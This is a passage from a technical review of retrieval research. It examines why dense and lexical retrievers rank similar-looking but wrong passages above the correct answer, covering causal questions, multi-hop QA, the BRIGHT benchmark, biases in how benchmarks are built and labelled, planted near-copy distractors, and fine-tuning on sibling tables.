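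Any retriever does worse in a larger collection, so Shin and colleagues also read 50 of DPR's errors. They attributed 44% to sentences that were close in meaning to the query but had no causal link to it. With only 50 errors, the true share could be about 30% to 58%. One query is about an explosion of sulfides in a factory, and the correct effect is that the workers suffered eye irritation and suffocation. DPR chose a sentence about a production facility that caught fire in 2003. That sentence shares no content word with the query, so the error comes from a similar subject, not lexical overlap.

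In another of their examples, DPR did choose a wrong passage that shares the question's content words. For "Why are clouds flat at the bottom?", its first result was "sometimes clouds aren't flat on the bottom, although they usually are." BGE-M3's first result was presented as an explanation but reviewed how clouds form instead. The passage that gives the reason begins "clouds are flat on the bottom because", so it also contains all the question's content words, and the simple model would rank it first. It has 45 words and DPR's choice has 11, so its length may explain the error better than its vocabulary does.

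Shin and colleagues then trained a retriever called Cawai to place a cause near its effect, with an extra loss that keeps its vectors close to the original model's. In the small pool, the DPR version of Cawai scored about the same as plain DPR (36.8% against 36.3%). With the Wikipedia sentences, it scored 20.4% against 16.0%, so the training helped only when there were many distractors.

Cawai also beat the ordinary retrievers most clearly on pairs with little overlap in wording. This agrees with the prediction only indirectly, because it compares two dense retrievers and doesn't give one retriever's error rate at each level of overlap. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the BGE version of Cawai ranked a correct passage first 35.0% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the model it started from.

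### Causal and factual questions under one retriever

No good study seems to have compared the same retriever on why-questions and factual questions over the same collection. Shin and colleagues' results come closest, and the difference looks dramatic at first. DPR put a correct passage first for 2.2% of the causal questions from Natural Questions, compared with 30.6% of Natural Questions as a whole.

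However, the two figures come from differently trained versions of DPR that searched different collections. The causal test had only 120 questions, and the general test measured success more loosely, by fuzzy matching of the answer text. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

One could easily run a better experiment by asking when and why each of a few hundred events happened, labeling the passages that answer each question, and comparing the error rates for the two kinds of question. The experiment would also have to record how many of the question's words each answer repeats, because the kind of question and the wording of the answer are separate factors. For example, "The bridge collapsed because of the wind" answers a why-question and restates it.

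### The sentence that prompted a question

Wang, Wirawarn and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracing*, studied a different causal link by having systems find the sentence that led someone to ask a given question. One student asked whether projecting a point several times still gives the same point. The lecturer's remark that "projecting twice gets me the same answer as one projection" had led the student to ask this, but retrieval systems returned details about projection matrices.

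The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method's first choice was right. The dense retriever is a small sentence-embedding model, and the reranker reorders that model's top five results.

| Source | Questions | Average number of sentences or turns | Random | BM25 | Dense | Reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 1,382 | 19 | 6 | 43 | 49 | 66 |
| Lectures | 210 | 526 | 0 | 8 | 26 | 30 |
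| Conversations | 671 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

News questions are short and usually mention the event or thing that prompted them, and retrieval by similarity works fairly well on them. Students phrase things differently from their lecturers, and retrieval by similarity does much worse on their questions. This fits the prediction, but a lecture also has about 28 times as many sentences to choose from, which would lower the scores anyway.

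Three methods did far worse than chance on the conversation data, probably because the item most similar to the query was the query itself. The query was one turn of a conversation, and the collection was all the turns of that conversation. These results are therefore probably weaker evidence that resemblance misleads than they appear, though they look like the strongest.

### Experiences that share a remedy

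The passage someone needs may also share neither words nor subject with the query. *Context-Triggered Associative Retrieval through Lexical Conditioning* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a food pantry with one attendant, where six households arrive at once. A record of how a theatre staggered its coat collection would suggest a remedy, while a record about the pantry's donation paperwork would resemble the situation more closely but would not help.

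Wang built four such situations, each with 32 or 33 past records to search. In each set, six records used the right remedy in a different setting, 12 were unrelated in both wording and remedy, and the other 14 or 15 resembled the situation but used a different remedy. Each method returned ten records per situation.

Dense retrieval, BM25 and a combination of the two all found none of the 24 relevant records. This is not very surprising, because there were enough lookalikes to fill all ten places. On 48 separate records used for calibration, the average cosine similarity with the situation was 0.88 for records with high BM25 scores and 0.57 for the rest. With a gap that large, a shared remedy can have little effect on the ranking.

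Wang then prioritized records with low BM25 scores and ranked those by cosine similarity, which found 21 of the 24. Picking at random among the low-scoring records would have found about 13, so the embedding carried some information about the remedy, which the lookalikes had hidden. In a larger library of 90 to 96 records per situation, the method found 13 of 50 relevant records, compared with 3 for dense retrieval, but missed all six that shared the situation's wording.

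These numbers don't measure how often the problem occurs. The four situations cover only two remedies, staggering arrivals and recovering proof that a job is already done. One encoder produced all the vectors, the same language model wrote and reviewed most of the texts, and Wang used the scores when constructing the material. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, and that low word overlap can help correct it when the relevant records are known to look different.

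*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,265 tasks to test a related ability, bringing up relevant earlier information unprompted. For example, a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi, and much later writes "I've arrived." The assistant should then bring up the cello. In three of the benchmark's five categories, more than 94% of these message pairs share no content words.

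GPT-4.1 responded correctly in 60.0% of tasks when it had the whole conversation and in 51.6% when an embedding model selected the most similar earlier messages for it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to retrieval that misses the crucial message, but their scores mix retrieval errors with the language model's own. The drop was larger on the control tasks, where the user had already dealt with the risk (from 76.8% to 62.6%), than on the tasks that needed a reminder (from 55.0% to 48.4%). Retrieval may therefore have missed the message that resolved the risk more often than the one that created it.

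### Documents that repeat the keywords

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *From Association to Causation*, describe a retrieval error in a real archive of 471 files on law, regulation and technology. The query was about how to assess the security of cross-border data transfers. The national guideline that sets out the procedure ranked sixth, below two documents about data collected by cars, which repeat "data", "cross-border", "security" and "assessment" throughout. The guideline uses these terms mainly in its section titles and describes the procedure in other words, much as passage B describes the collapse.

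This is one query, and the error was mild because the top three documents were relevant regulations. To study the problem further, Liu and colleagues had to create examples of it. They wrote short documents on eight themes, with one answer and two keyword-stuffed distractors per theme. The similarity search never ranked the answer first. The answer's average rank was 2.88, and the distractors' was 2.00. Eight themes written to contain the problem can illustrate it but can't show how common it is, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

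They also tested a method that ignores the shared words. It extracts up to 15 keywords from each candidate document, removes those that match or nearly match the query's keywords, and compares the query with the average vector of the remaining keywords. This raised the answer's average rank to 1.25 on the eight themes, but made retrieval much worse on three public collections.

| Collection | nDCG@10, ordinary similarity | nDCG@10, shared words removed |
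|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.642 | 0.157 |
| NFCorpus | 0.317 | 0.136 |
| ArguAna | 0.398 | 0.213 |

Liu and colleagues explain that the right document in these collections usually restates the query. SciFact, for example, pairs scientific claims with abstracts that report the same findings, so shared words indicate relevance. This fits the prediction, but when the researchers split the queries by their overlap with the retrieved documents, the method did worse in both halves. An average of at most 15 keywords is a poor summary of a document, which alone could explain much of the drop. Testing a version that kept the shared keywords in the average would have separated the two explanations.

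### Chains of evidence

Some questions need two passages but describe only the first directly. *Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (Sidiropoulos et al., 2021) gives the example "Where is the multinational company founded by Robert Smith headquartered?" A passage on Robert Smith names the company, General Mills, and a passage on General Mills gives its headquarters. The General Mills passage may share "multinational" and "headquartered" with the question, but so do passages on many other companies. The words that distinguish it, such as the company's name, appear in the Smith passage but not in the question.

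HotpotQA is a set of questions that each need evidence from two Wikipedia passages. Sidiropoulos and colleagues measured how often a retriever's top two results were the two right passages. BM25 scored 12.7%. DPR scored 11.6% when they trained it on a single small graphics card and 25.2% when other researchers trained it on eight large ones. How dense retrieval compares with word matching on this test therefore depends heavily on the computing power used for training.

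MDR, a multi-hop version of DPR, reached 67.7% with comparable hardware. It retrieves a passage, encodes the question again together with that passage, and searches a second time. The second query contains "General Mills". Dense retrieval can evidently find the second passage once the query includes the words that identify it.

Shared words can both help and mislead retrievers within the same dataset. In one published error, the question asks for the defence counsel of a German woman who underwent Catholic exorcism rites in the year before her death. The passage on Anneliese Michel repeats that phrase almost exactly, and a hybrid system found it by choosing its first passage with BM25 and a reranker. MDR instead returned a passage on an Austrian woman accused of witchcraft.

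Another question asks which American professional poker player starred in the 2015 film *Extraction*. The hybrid, which relied on word matching, ranked Allen Cunningham's passage first. That passage calls him "an American professional poker player" but does not mention the film. MDR retrieved the film's passage and used it to find the right answer, Dan Bilzerian. Word matching failed here because the question's most striking phrase described the answer instead of the film, which was the starting point.

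Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization*, compared retrievers on 200 HotpotQA questions and 500 from a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The retrievers searched only the passages supplied with each question, which were split into short chunks. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each retriever found every passage in the chain.

| Dataset | Chunks returned | Word matching | Dense | Both combined |
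|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3 | 54.0 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| HotpotQA | 16 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 80.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 3 | 36.8 | 47.2 | 38.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 16 | 52.4 | 75.6 | 62.8 |

Neither method is better at chains of evidence in general. Word matching leads on HotpotQA when only the top three results count, and Sidiropoulos and colleagues note that HotpotQA questions often share a lot of wording with their passages. Dense retrieval leads on 2WikiMultiHopQA, partly because its results cover more passages. A chain needs at least two passages, and dense retrieval's first three chunks came from 2.8 different passages on average, compared with 1.3 for word matching. However, 22% of the passages dense retrieval returned were irrelevant, compared with 3% for word matching.

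Complete-chain scores also don't measure how often the missing passage was the one the question doesn't describe, which is the number that matters most for the lexical trap.

### Questions that need reasoning

For some questions, a reader can recognise the right document only by reasoning about it. Suppose someone asks why a houseplant wilts although it gets water every day. The most useful document might be an article on how roots take up oxygen that doesn't mention houseplants or wilting, while many pages on wilting houseplants repeat the question's wording and contain advice to water more.

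In 2025, Su, Yen and colleagues presented BRIGHT, a benchmark for such questions. *QReason* (2026) describes it as 1,384 real-world queries that require a system to infer the connection to the right document, for instance by working out a program's logic or the theorem a problem depends on. According to *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026), seven of BRIGHT's 12 parts come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and cover subjects such as biology, economics and robotics. Two are about programming and three about mathematics.

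In the first results on BRIGHT, BM25 averaged an nDCG@10 of only 14.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, and its scores on the 12 parts ranged from 4.9 to 27.2. Dense retrievers built for general use did little better, and some did worse. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports that Sentence-T5-XL, an older dense model, averages 39.6 on ten ordinary retrieval sets and 16.0 on BRIGHT.

The next table collects averages published in 2026. They come from different papers with somewhat different test procedures, so small gaps mean little.

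| System | Approach | BRIGHT average |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | General dense retriever | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | General dense retriever | 14.0 |
| BM25 | Word matching | 14.5 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | General dense retriever | 16.5 |
| ReasonIR-8B | Dense, trained for reasoning questions | 24.4 |
| DIVER-Retriever-4B | Dense, trained for reasoning questions | 28.9 |
| DIVER-Retriever-4B with GPT-4 | Language model expands the query first | 32.1 |
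| AURA | Retriever reasons before it searches | 34.7 |
| NeMo | Agent that searches repeatedly | 52.9 |
| RARG+ | Agent that searches repeatedly | 53.4 |

*Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports the figures for general dense retrievers, and *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) reports those for BM25 and the two retrievers trained for reasoning. Training for this kind of question roughly doubled the score of a general dense retriever. ReasonIR-8B still failed the combined test in ColDeR more than 90% of the time, so a model can improve greatly on BRIGHT and remain vulnerable to a short passage that repeats a name.

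The next gain came from using GPT-4 to expand each question before the search, which raised DIVER's average by 3.2 points in *Learning When to Think* (2026). Expansion helped BM25, which matches words, the most. This suggests that missing vocabulary is a large part of the difficulty, since BM25 can gain only if the expansion adds words that the right documents contain. In the houseplant example, an expansion that mentions roots and oxygen would help the search find the right article.

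AURA does this reasoning inside the retriever and adjusts the amount to each question. But reasoning before encoding is not enough by itself. Search-R3-Small and UME-R1-2B, two embedding models that reason first, averaged 11.9 and 10.4 in the *Reasoning Quality Matters* comparison, below Sentence-T5-XL, which encodes the question directly.

The highest scores come from agents, which are language models that search, read the results and search again. *A New Role for Relevance* (July 2026) reports 53.4 for RARG+, whose agent uses relevance to guide its search of the collection, and 52.9 for NeMo, which fetches 20 full documents with each search and has a language model rerank them. NeMo makes about eight tool calls per question. Like MDR, these systems can use words from documents they have already found, and they see the question when they judge each document.

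Low scores on BRIGHT show that the right document was often missing from the top of the list, but not how often a lexical trap was responsible. A lexical distractor, a passage on a related topic or an unlabelled answer could have taken its place. BM25's low average does show that the right documents seldom stand out by sharing the question's words, which is the condition under which the simple model predicts traps. Finding out how many of the wrong first results are traps would require reading them.

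Newer benchmarks extend the idea. R2MED has eight sets of medical questions that need reasoning. *DecisionRank* (2026), a paper on rerankers, reports a first-stage nDCG@10 of 24.7 on R2MED and 43.7 on BEIR, but the two scores come from different retrievers. OBLIQ-Bench, which *SmallReason-ColBERT* uses as an extra test, has queries about stance, intent and irony. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test for research agents, Qwen3-Embedding-8B found 7.7% of the relevant documents in its first five results and 61.3% in its first thousand.

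## Whether the effect is produced by the test sets

Dense retrievers that almost always failed ColDeR's combined test still ranked the right document in the top ten for most questions in ordinary search. Ordinary test collections may contain few lexical traps or score them leniently, and the special test sets may consist of traps that rarely occur elsewhere. Each explanation is partly true because of how people chose the questions, passages and labels.

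### Where benchmark questions come from

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016), the dataset on which many dense retrievers train, sampled about a million questions from Bing's search logs. Bing returned about ten web passages for each question, and human editors wrote an answer from them and marked the passages they had used. The collection for search tests contains all 8.8 million of these passages and counts the marked ones as the correct results. Natural Questions similarly starts from real Google queries, and annotators looked for each answer in a Wikipedia article that Google had ranked near the top.

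SQuAD's annotators worked in the opposite order, choosing an answer in a Wikipedia passage and then writing a question about it. People who write a question with the passage in front of them tend to reuse its words. Someone reading passage B might ask "What set the deck twisting from side to side?", and eight of those nine words appear in the passage. BM25 would find B easily from that question, but not from one that only names the bridge.

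BM25's nDCG@10 was close to 80 out of 100 in Zeng and colleagues' SQuAD tests, but *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) reports 32.9 on Natural Questions. Part of this gap comes from collection size, since SQuAD covers only 536 articles.

Questions written by language models can have the same problem, so Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) filtered theirs in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* They rejected any question that shared four consecutive words with its source passage, had the model paraphrase the rest, and applied the filter again. BM25 still ranked the right chunk first for 36.3% of the final questions, compared with 22.7% for a set of questions that real readers had asked about research papers.

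Overlap is high in MS MARCO even though searchers type their questions before seeing any passage and so can't copy its words. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperlink-induced Pre-training for Passage Retrieval in Open-domain Question Answering*, measured the share of a question's tokens that occur in its correct passage. The average was 65.7% in MS MARCO, 60.7% in Natural Questions and 48.7% in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. About 55% of the Natural Questions training questions refer to the title of the article that holds the answer, and nearly all the others share some other entity with the passage. In the bridge example, passage A contains 57% of the question's tokens and passage B contains 14%, so by this measure A looks much more like a typical correct passage than B.

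### Questions that Bing could not answer

One reason for the high overlap may be that Bing chose the candidate passages. When none of them answered a question, the editors marked it as having no answer, and the search task leaves it out. Gupta and MacAvaney (2022), in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, report that this removed 38% of the training questions and 45% of the development questions. They read 150 of the removed questions and found only four badly formed. They searched the collection for answers to 50 of the others, using four ranking models, and found answers to 35. In those cases Bing had presumably ranked about ten passages without a full answer above one that had it. Favoring passages that share words with the question would produce this result, but so would many other errors.

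The removal also changed the mix of questions, taking out 46.7% of the development questions that ask for a description but only 28.2% of those that ask for a location. Questions containing the word "why", whose answers can most easily use different words from the question, make up 1.7% of MS MARCO.

The missing questions would not necessarily lower the scores. Gupta and MacAvaney simulated a stricter removal by keeping only the questions whose answer Bing had ranked first. ANCE's MRR@10 was 0.240 on these questions and 0.260 on the full development set, while BM25's was 0.174 and 0.187. So the questions whose answers Bing had ranked lower were, if anything, slightly easier for these systems. But every system in this experiment only reordered BM25's first 100 results, so most answers that share few words with the question could not be returned.

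### Labels for passages that earlier systems returned

When a retriever ranks an unlabelled passage first, the score can't be used to tell whether that passage is a lexical distractor or another answer. Mackenzie, Petri and Moffat (2021), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection*, found that 94.4% of the 6,980 development questions have only one passage labelled correct, and that no passages are labelled wrong. For the question "how long is super bowl game", BM25's first three results all give the length, but only the third is labelled. When Mackenzie and colleagues also treated up to 20 similar passages per question as correct, scores changed a lot, but the order of 75 systems stayed nearly the same. So the labels are good enough for comparing systems, but too few for counting lexical distractors.

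BEIR combines 18 existing datasets. In many of them, annotators judged only the documents that earlier search systems had returned, and the scoring treats all others as irrelevant. The earlier system for BioASQ matched terms, and seven of the eight search methods used for Signal-1M, a set of tweets, relied on shared words. If an answer shares no words with the question, annotators may never have judged it, in which case a dense retriever that finds it gets no credit.

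On TREC-COVID, which has 50 queries about the pandemic, Thakur and colleagues counted how many of each system's first ten results no annotator had judged. They then judged those 980 query-document pairs themselves, without knowing which system had returned them.

| Model | Unjudged in first ten | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| ColBERT | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
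| ANCE | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| DPR | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |
| TAS-B | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |

The extra judgements moved ANCE from level with BM25 to 6.7 points ahead. This weakens one argument that dense retrievers match words too little, which relied partly on BM25's early lead on BEIR, but doesn't remove it, because DPR and TAS-B stayed far behind BM25. The other collections may be more skewed than this one, where many different systems had contributed candidates.

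Skewed labels can also hide the effect. Suppose the bridge collection has a third passage that names the bridge and explains its collapse. If annotators judged only BM25's results, that passage is labeled relevant and B is unlabeled. A retriever that ranks the third passage first, A second and B hundredth then gets a perfect score.

The same study found an unintended surface bias toward short documents. On TREC-COVID, the documents in TAS-B's first ten results had a median length of 10 words, compared with 160 for ANCE, and TAS-B scored 17.3 points lower. Thakur and colleagues attribute this bias to the loss function.

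Ren, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval*, suggest that high overlap between queries and labelled documents is probably one reason BM25 looks robust on some BEIR sets. They also sorted the queries by type and found that none in SciFact, and fewer than 2% in ArguAna and SciDocs, are questions. An average score over BEIR is therefore weak evidence of whether retrievers rank answers above distractors.

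*HAKARI-Bench* (2026) draws its candidates from both BM25 and a dense retriever. According to its documentation, this reduces the lexical bias but does not fully remove it.

### On-topic passages without the answer

A benchmark can measure this effect only if it contains passages that share a query's words without answering it, and somebody has identified them. Small collections may hold few such passages. SciFact, for example, has 5,183 documents, so a query presumably has few candidates on exactly its subject. Large collections hold plenty, such as other passages from the same Wikipedia article, but nobody has recorded which of them fail to answer the question. In MS MARCO, the passages closest to a query are also likely to answer it because of how the collection was built. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) quotes the organisers of a related competition as saying that every passage is in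 the collection because Bing had linked it to one of the dataset's questions. Company archives differ because they keep old versions and near-identical records.

Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Coverage, Not Averages* that the queries also leave out many subjects. They grouped the entities in NFCorpus, a medical collection in BEIR, into 326 clusters. The queries mention nothing from about half of the clusters, and 26 clusters contain 17.3% of the documents but account for only 1.1% of the queries. Some labels are also impossible to satisfy. For the query "Arkansas", the documents labeled correct report research done there but never mention the state.

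Killingback and Zamani (2025) object in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* that several BEIR sets use a written reply to a question as the document to find. People tend to repeat a question's terms when they reply to it, so scores on these sets probably overstate how well retrieval works. MTEB takes many of its retrieval tasks from BEIR and has the same weakness.

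CRUMB, the proposed alternative, has eight tasks with more complex queries, and the best model averaged an nDCG@10 of only 0.346. Models had the most trouble ranking the top results when queries and documents shared little wording, or when shared wording was a poor guide to relevance. For example, one query asks for "German spy comedy films, or 2000s comedy-drama mystery films". A page on a German spy drama matches much of that query but is not a correct result.

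*OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) reports that strong retrieval systems now differ only marginally on MS MARCO, BEIR and MTEB, and that there are signs of the same on BRIGHT. The claim about BRIGHT is hard to reconcile with the wide spread of published average scores on it.

### Accuracy by degree of overlap

Zhou and colleagues divided the development questions of Natural Questions into five groups by the share of each question's tokens that appear in the correct passage. All the retrievers had higher top-20 accuracy on questions with more overlap. Among retrievers without fine-tuning, BM25 did best when the share was above 80%. Below that, the researchers' own model, HLP, did best. It had been trained on pairs of Wikipedia passages connected by hyperlinks.

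This result agrees with the prediction that retrievers do worse when the answer uses different words from the question, and it suggests that dense retrievers depend on overlap less than BM25 does. It doesn't show that distractors caused the errors, because the measure counts any passage in the first 20 that contains the answer, and questions with little overlap may be harder for other reasons, such as vague wording.

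Klearman and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They scored each query by how well its entity clusters matched those of its correct documents. The best-matched third of queries had an nDCG@10 0.13 to 0.17 higher than the worst-matched third when they compared queries whose correct documents were similarly spread across subjects.

### Competition problems with planted near-copies

Some researchers avoid the weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks by planting distractors. In *MathNet*, Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026) collected olympiad problems from 47 countries and had Gemini 3 Flash write variants of them for a test, MathNet-Retrieve. One problem asks for all positive integers $n$ such that, for every divisor $d$ of $n$, the number $d+1$ either divides $n$ or is prime. The easy variant changes the letters and reorders the conditions, while the hard variant asks about a theatre manager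 who arranges $n$ seats into grids, but both are mathematically equivalent to the original. The collection also contains near-misses, which keep the original wording but change the formulas to make a different problem.

In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) used 500 of these problems as queries and searched the full collection of 117,088 problems and variants. The paper is inconsistent about whether the original problem or the variant is the query, but in its worked example the query is the original problem and the correct result is a variant. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the correct variant was the first result, in the first five, or in the first ten.

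| Embedding model | Correct variant | First | First five | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-001 | Easy | 12.2 | 89.8 | 97.6 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | Hard | 0.0 | 10.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Easy | 8.6 | 86.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Hard | 0.0 | 2.8 | 21.0 |

Neither model ever ranked the hard variant first. In 95.2% to 99.8% of the misses, depending on the model and level, the first result had more surface similarity to the query than the correct variant did. Surface similarity is the average of word overlap, closeness in edit distance, and length ratio.

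One query asks for which $n$ the sum $\sqrt{x-1}+\dots+\sqrt{x-n}$ is less than $x$ for every real $x\ge n$. The top result was the same text with "less than" changed to "greater than", with a cosine similarity of 0.860. A version with a product in place of the sum came second. The correct variant, which writes the same sum more compactly and uses $m$ instead of $n$, came fourth at 0.821.

The 0.0% partly reflects the scoring. Both levels use the same collection and differ only in which variant counts as correct. At the hard level, a retriever that ranks the easy variant first gets no credit, even though that variant is also equivalent to the query. According to the paper's counts, some equivalent variant came first for 74 of the 500 queries (14.8%) with the Gemini model and 50 (10.0%) with the Qwen model.

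A near-miss still came first for 420 and 446 queries (84.0% and 89.2%). Each problem has three equivalent variants and about three near-misses, so a model choosing among them at random would pick a near-miss about half the time. Both models therefore strongly preferred the near-misses. The 95.2% to 99.8% figure is less informative, at least at the hard level, because the hard variants keep so little of the original wording that almost any other variant of the same problem would be more similar to the query.

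Few ordinary collections contain a copy of a text with one inequality reversed, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday search. But near-copies do occur naturally, as in the operational tables that Tian and colleagues obtained from a company.

### Household tasks with different objects

Rashid and Kellis ran the same kind of test on records of an AI agent doing chores in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. They took 336 records from *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025). Each record contains an instruction, such as putting a heated object somewhere, followed by the agent's steps. The queries were 118 other instructions, and a record was correct if it had the same task type as the query, out of six types. The wording was not disguised. The table gives the percentage of queries with a correct record in first place under three definitions of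 "correct".

| A correct record must have | Random ranking | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same task type | 16.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 50.0 |
| The same type and a different object | 15.3 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| The same type, a different object and a different receptacle | 14.1 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

Rashid and Kellis conclude that the retrievers follow the literal names of objects instead of the structure of the task. The names clearly matter a lot, but a score below chance doesn't mean that the retrievers chose the wrong procedure. For the query "Place a remote control on the sofa", a record of putting a remote control in an armchair counts as an error in the last two rows, though it would be a useful result.

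About 58% of the Qwen model's first results had both the right task type and the same object (the first row minus the second). Only about 25% had the wrong task type, and these are the errors that resemble lexical traps. With 118 queries, the model's 11.0% is too close to 14.1% to establish that it did worse than chance.

### A crude reranker as a check on the test set

Rashid and Kellis also re-sorted each list of ten results by the surface similarity score alone. They measured the effect as the share of the possible improvement that the re-sorting achieved:

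$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{Hit@1 after}-\text{Hit@1 before}}{\text{Hit@10}-\text{Hit@1 before}}$$

On the easy mathematics variants, the re-sorting lowered Hit@1 from 12.2% to about 4.4% for the Gemini model (a share of −9.1%) and from 8.6% to about 4.4% for the Qwen model (−4.8%). On the hard variants it changed nothing, since Hit@1 was already zero. On the household tasks that required a different object, it helped all three models, with shares of 25.9% for Qwen, 36.4% for Gemini and 32.1% for MiniLM. Language model rerankers helped in both domains.

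The proposed explanation is that the two test sets differ in how their wording varies. In MathNet-Retrieve, the equivalent problems lost much of the original wording while the near-misses kept it, so results that share more words with the query are less likely to be correct. In the household records, the wording varies by accident, and a verb such as "heat" still indicates the type of task. Re-sorting by action verbs alone produced most of the improvement on 40 of the queries, and the other words contributed little. Rashid and Kellis recommend the crude reranker as an easy way to find out which kind of test set one has.

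The check is easy to misread because crude re-sorting will also damage a good ranking on an ordinary test set. If a retriever already puts the right passage first 90% of the time, re-sorting can spoil many more results than it can fix, so a fall in Hit@1 is not evidence of planted distractors. The check is most informative when Hit@1 is low before re-sorting.

In the household result, the reranker compared each query with only the short task description in a record, whereas the embedding models encoded the whole record, steps included. Some of the reranker's gain may therefore come from ignoring the steps, which could dilute the description. A more direct check would be to count how often an incorrect passage shares more of the question's words than the correct one does.

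### Whether better retrieval changed the final answers

To find out whether these ranking errors matter, Rashid and Kellis had the language model DeepSeek-v4-flash attempt 210 of the mathematics problems with no extra text, with a similarly worded problem of unrelated structure, and with an equivalent problem and its solution. It solved 67% to 70% of the problems in each condition. Compared with no extra text, the equivalent problem and solution helped on 10 problems and hurt on 13, while the similarly worded problem helped on 8 and hurt on 11.

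The explanation is that the model's output was limited to 32,768 tokens, and about 31% of attempts reached that limit before finishing. On the 127 problems that the model finished under all three conditions, it was right 97.6% to 100% of the time, whatever text it had received. Most of its errors came from running out of tokens, so better retrieval had almost nothing to improve. In an earlier pilot, which the researchers discarded, the limit cut off 50% to 53% of answers when the model received extra text and 38.6% when it didn't.

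The result therefore applies to a model that could already solve the problems. Wen and colleagues tested seven models on 35 problems, and some did much better when given a related problem and solution that experts had chosen. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale rose from 84.8% to 97.3%, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.1% to 87.5%. With so few problems, most of the differences are uncertain. Retrieval matters far more when the language model can't know the answer, as in Tian and colleagues' table tests.

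### Reading a retrieval score

Three things help to interpret a published score.

- BM25's score on the same test. A high one means that the questions share distinctive words with their answers, so a dense retriever can do well without recognising an answer. A score near zero suggests that somebody removed the shared words, as in TCR-Bench. If annotators judged only the results of word matching, BM25's score is also too high relative to the others.
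- Whether the test contains planted distractors, and how the designers made them. Without any, a good score is no evidence that a retriever avoids lexical traps. With them, the failure rate depends on how closely the distractors copy the question and on whether other correct results count as errors.
- The gap between the first place and the first five or ten. A large gap means that the retriever finds the answer but ranks something else above it. For Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on SQuAD, the gap between the first place and the first five was 19 percentage points with the passages alone and 76 once the pool held paraphrases of the questions. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B on the easy mathematics variants, it was 78.

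Small differences on tests with planted distractors call for caution because the answer and the distractor have such close scores. Rashid and Kellis ran the mathematics queries through two hosted copies of Qwen3-Embedding-8B with identical weights. The two copies' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.9947, but for 18 of the 500 queries, only one copy ranked the hard variant in the first ten, and in 17 of those 18 cases it was the same copy.

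## Whether retraining, hybrid search or reranking repairs it

The training view and the single-vector view imply different repairs. If the training examples are at fault, better ones should teach the same model to rank passage B above passage A without much damage elsewhere. If the single vector is at fault, retraining should help little or do damage elsewhere, and the repair requires a system that keeps more of the passage or processes it together with the question. Tian and colleagues tried both kinds of repair on the sibling tables of TCR-Bench, using the same 209 questions, so the results can be compared.

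### Retraining on sibling tables

Tian and colleagues tried the remedy implied by the training view. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with each question's right table as the correct result and the other tables in its group as negatives. The right table then ranked first for 49.3% of questions, up from 18.2%. When the model found the right group, it chose the right table 69.1% of the time, up from 29.0%.

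These scores come from the same 209 questions the model trained on, because the benchmark has no separate training set. Even so, the model missed half of them, perhaps partly because training cut each table to its first 512 tokens, while the tables run to thousands. The row with the answer would often have been missing, so the model would have had to memorise which table goes with which question.

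Fine-tuning on TCR-Bench did not improve retrieval from the industry partner's operational tables. The model ranked the right table first for 6.5% of questions there, compared with 7.8% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the operational tables instead raised this to 44.2%, but that model ranked the right table first for only 4.3% of questions on TCR-Bench.

The training also damaged ordinary table search. In samples from two public collections, the share of queries for which the right table ranked first fell from 41.4% to 18.4% on TabFact and from 32.5% to 15.2% on FeTaQA. This may be because training separated sibling tables partly by pushing all tables apart. The typical cosine distance between siblings rose from 0.11 to 0.48, but the average distance between any two tables in the benchmark also rose, from 0.49 to 0.95.

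Mixing the two kinds of training data did not help much. With equal numbers of examples from TabFact, FeTaQA and TCR-Bench, the best result on the operational tables was 11.7%, and that model scored below the original on TabFact. But TCR-Bench had only 209 questions, each repeated about 35 times to make up its share of the mixture. A model is unlikely to learn to judge answerability in general from so few questions, so the experiment does not show what a large and varied set would do.

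### The study behind the 40% figure

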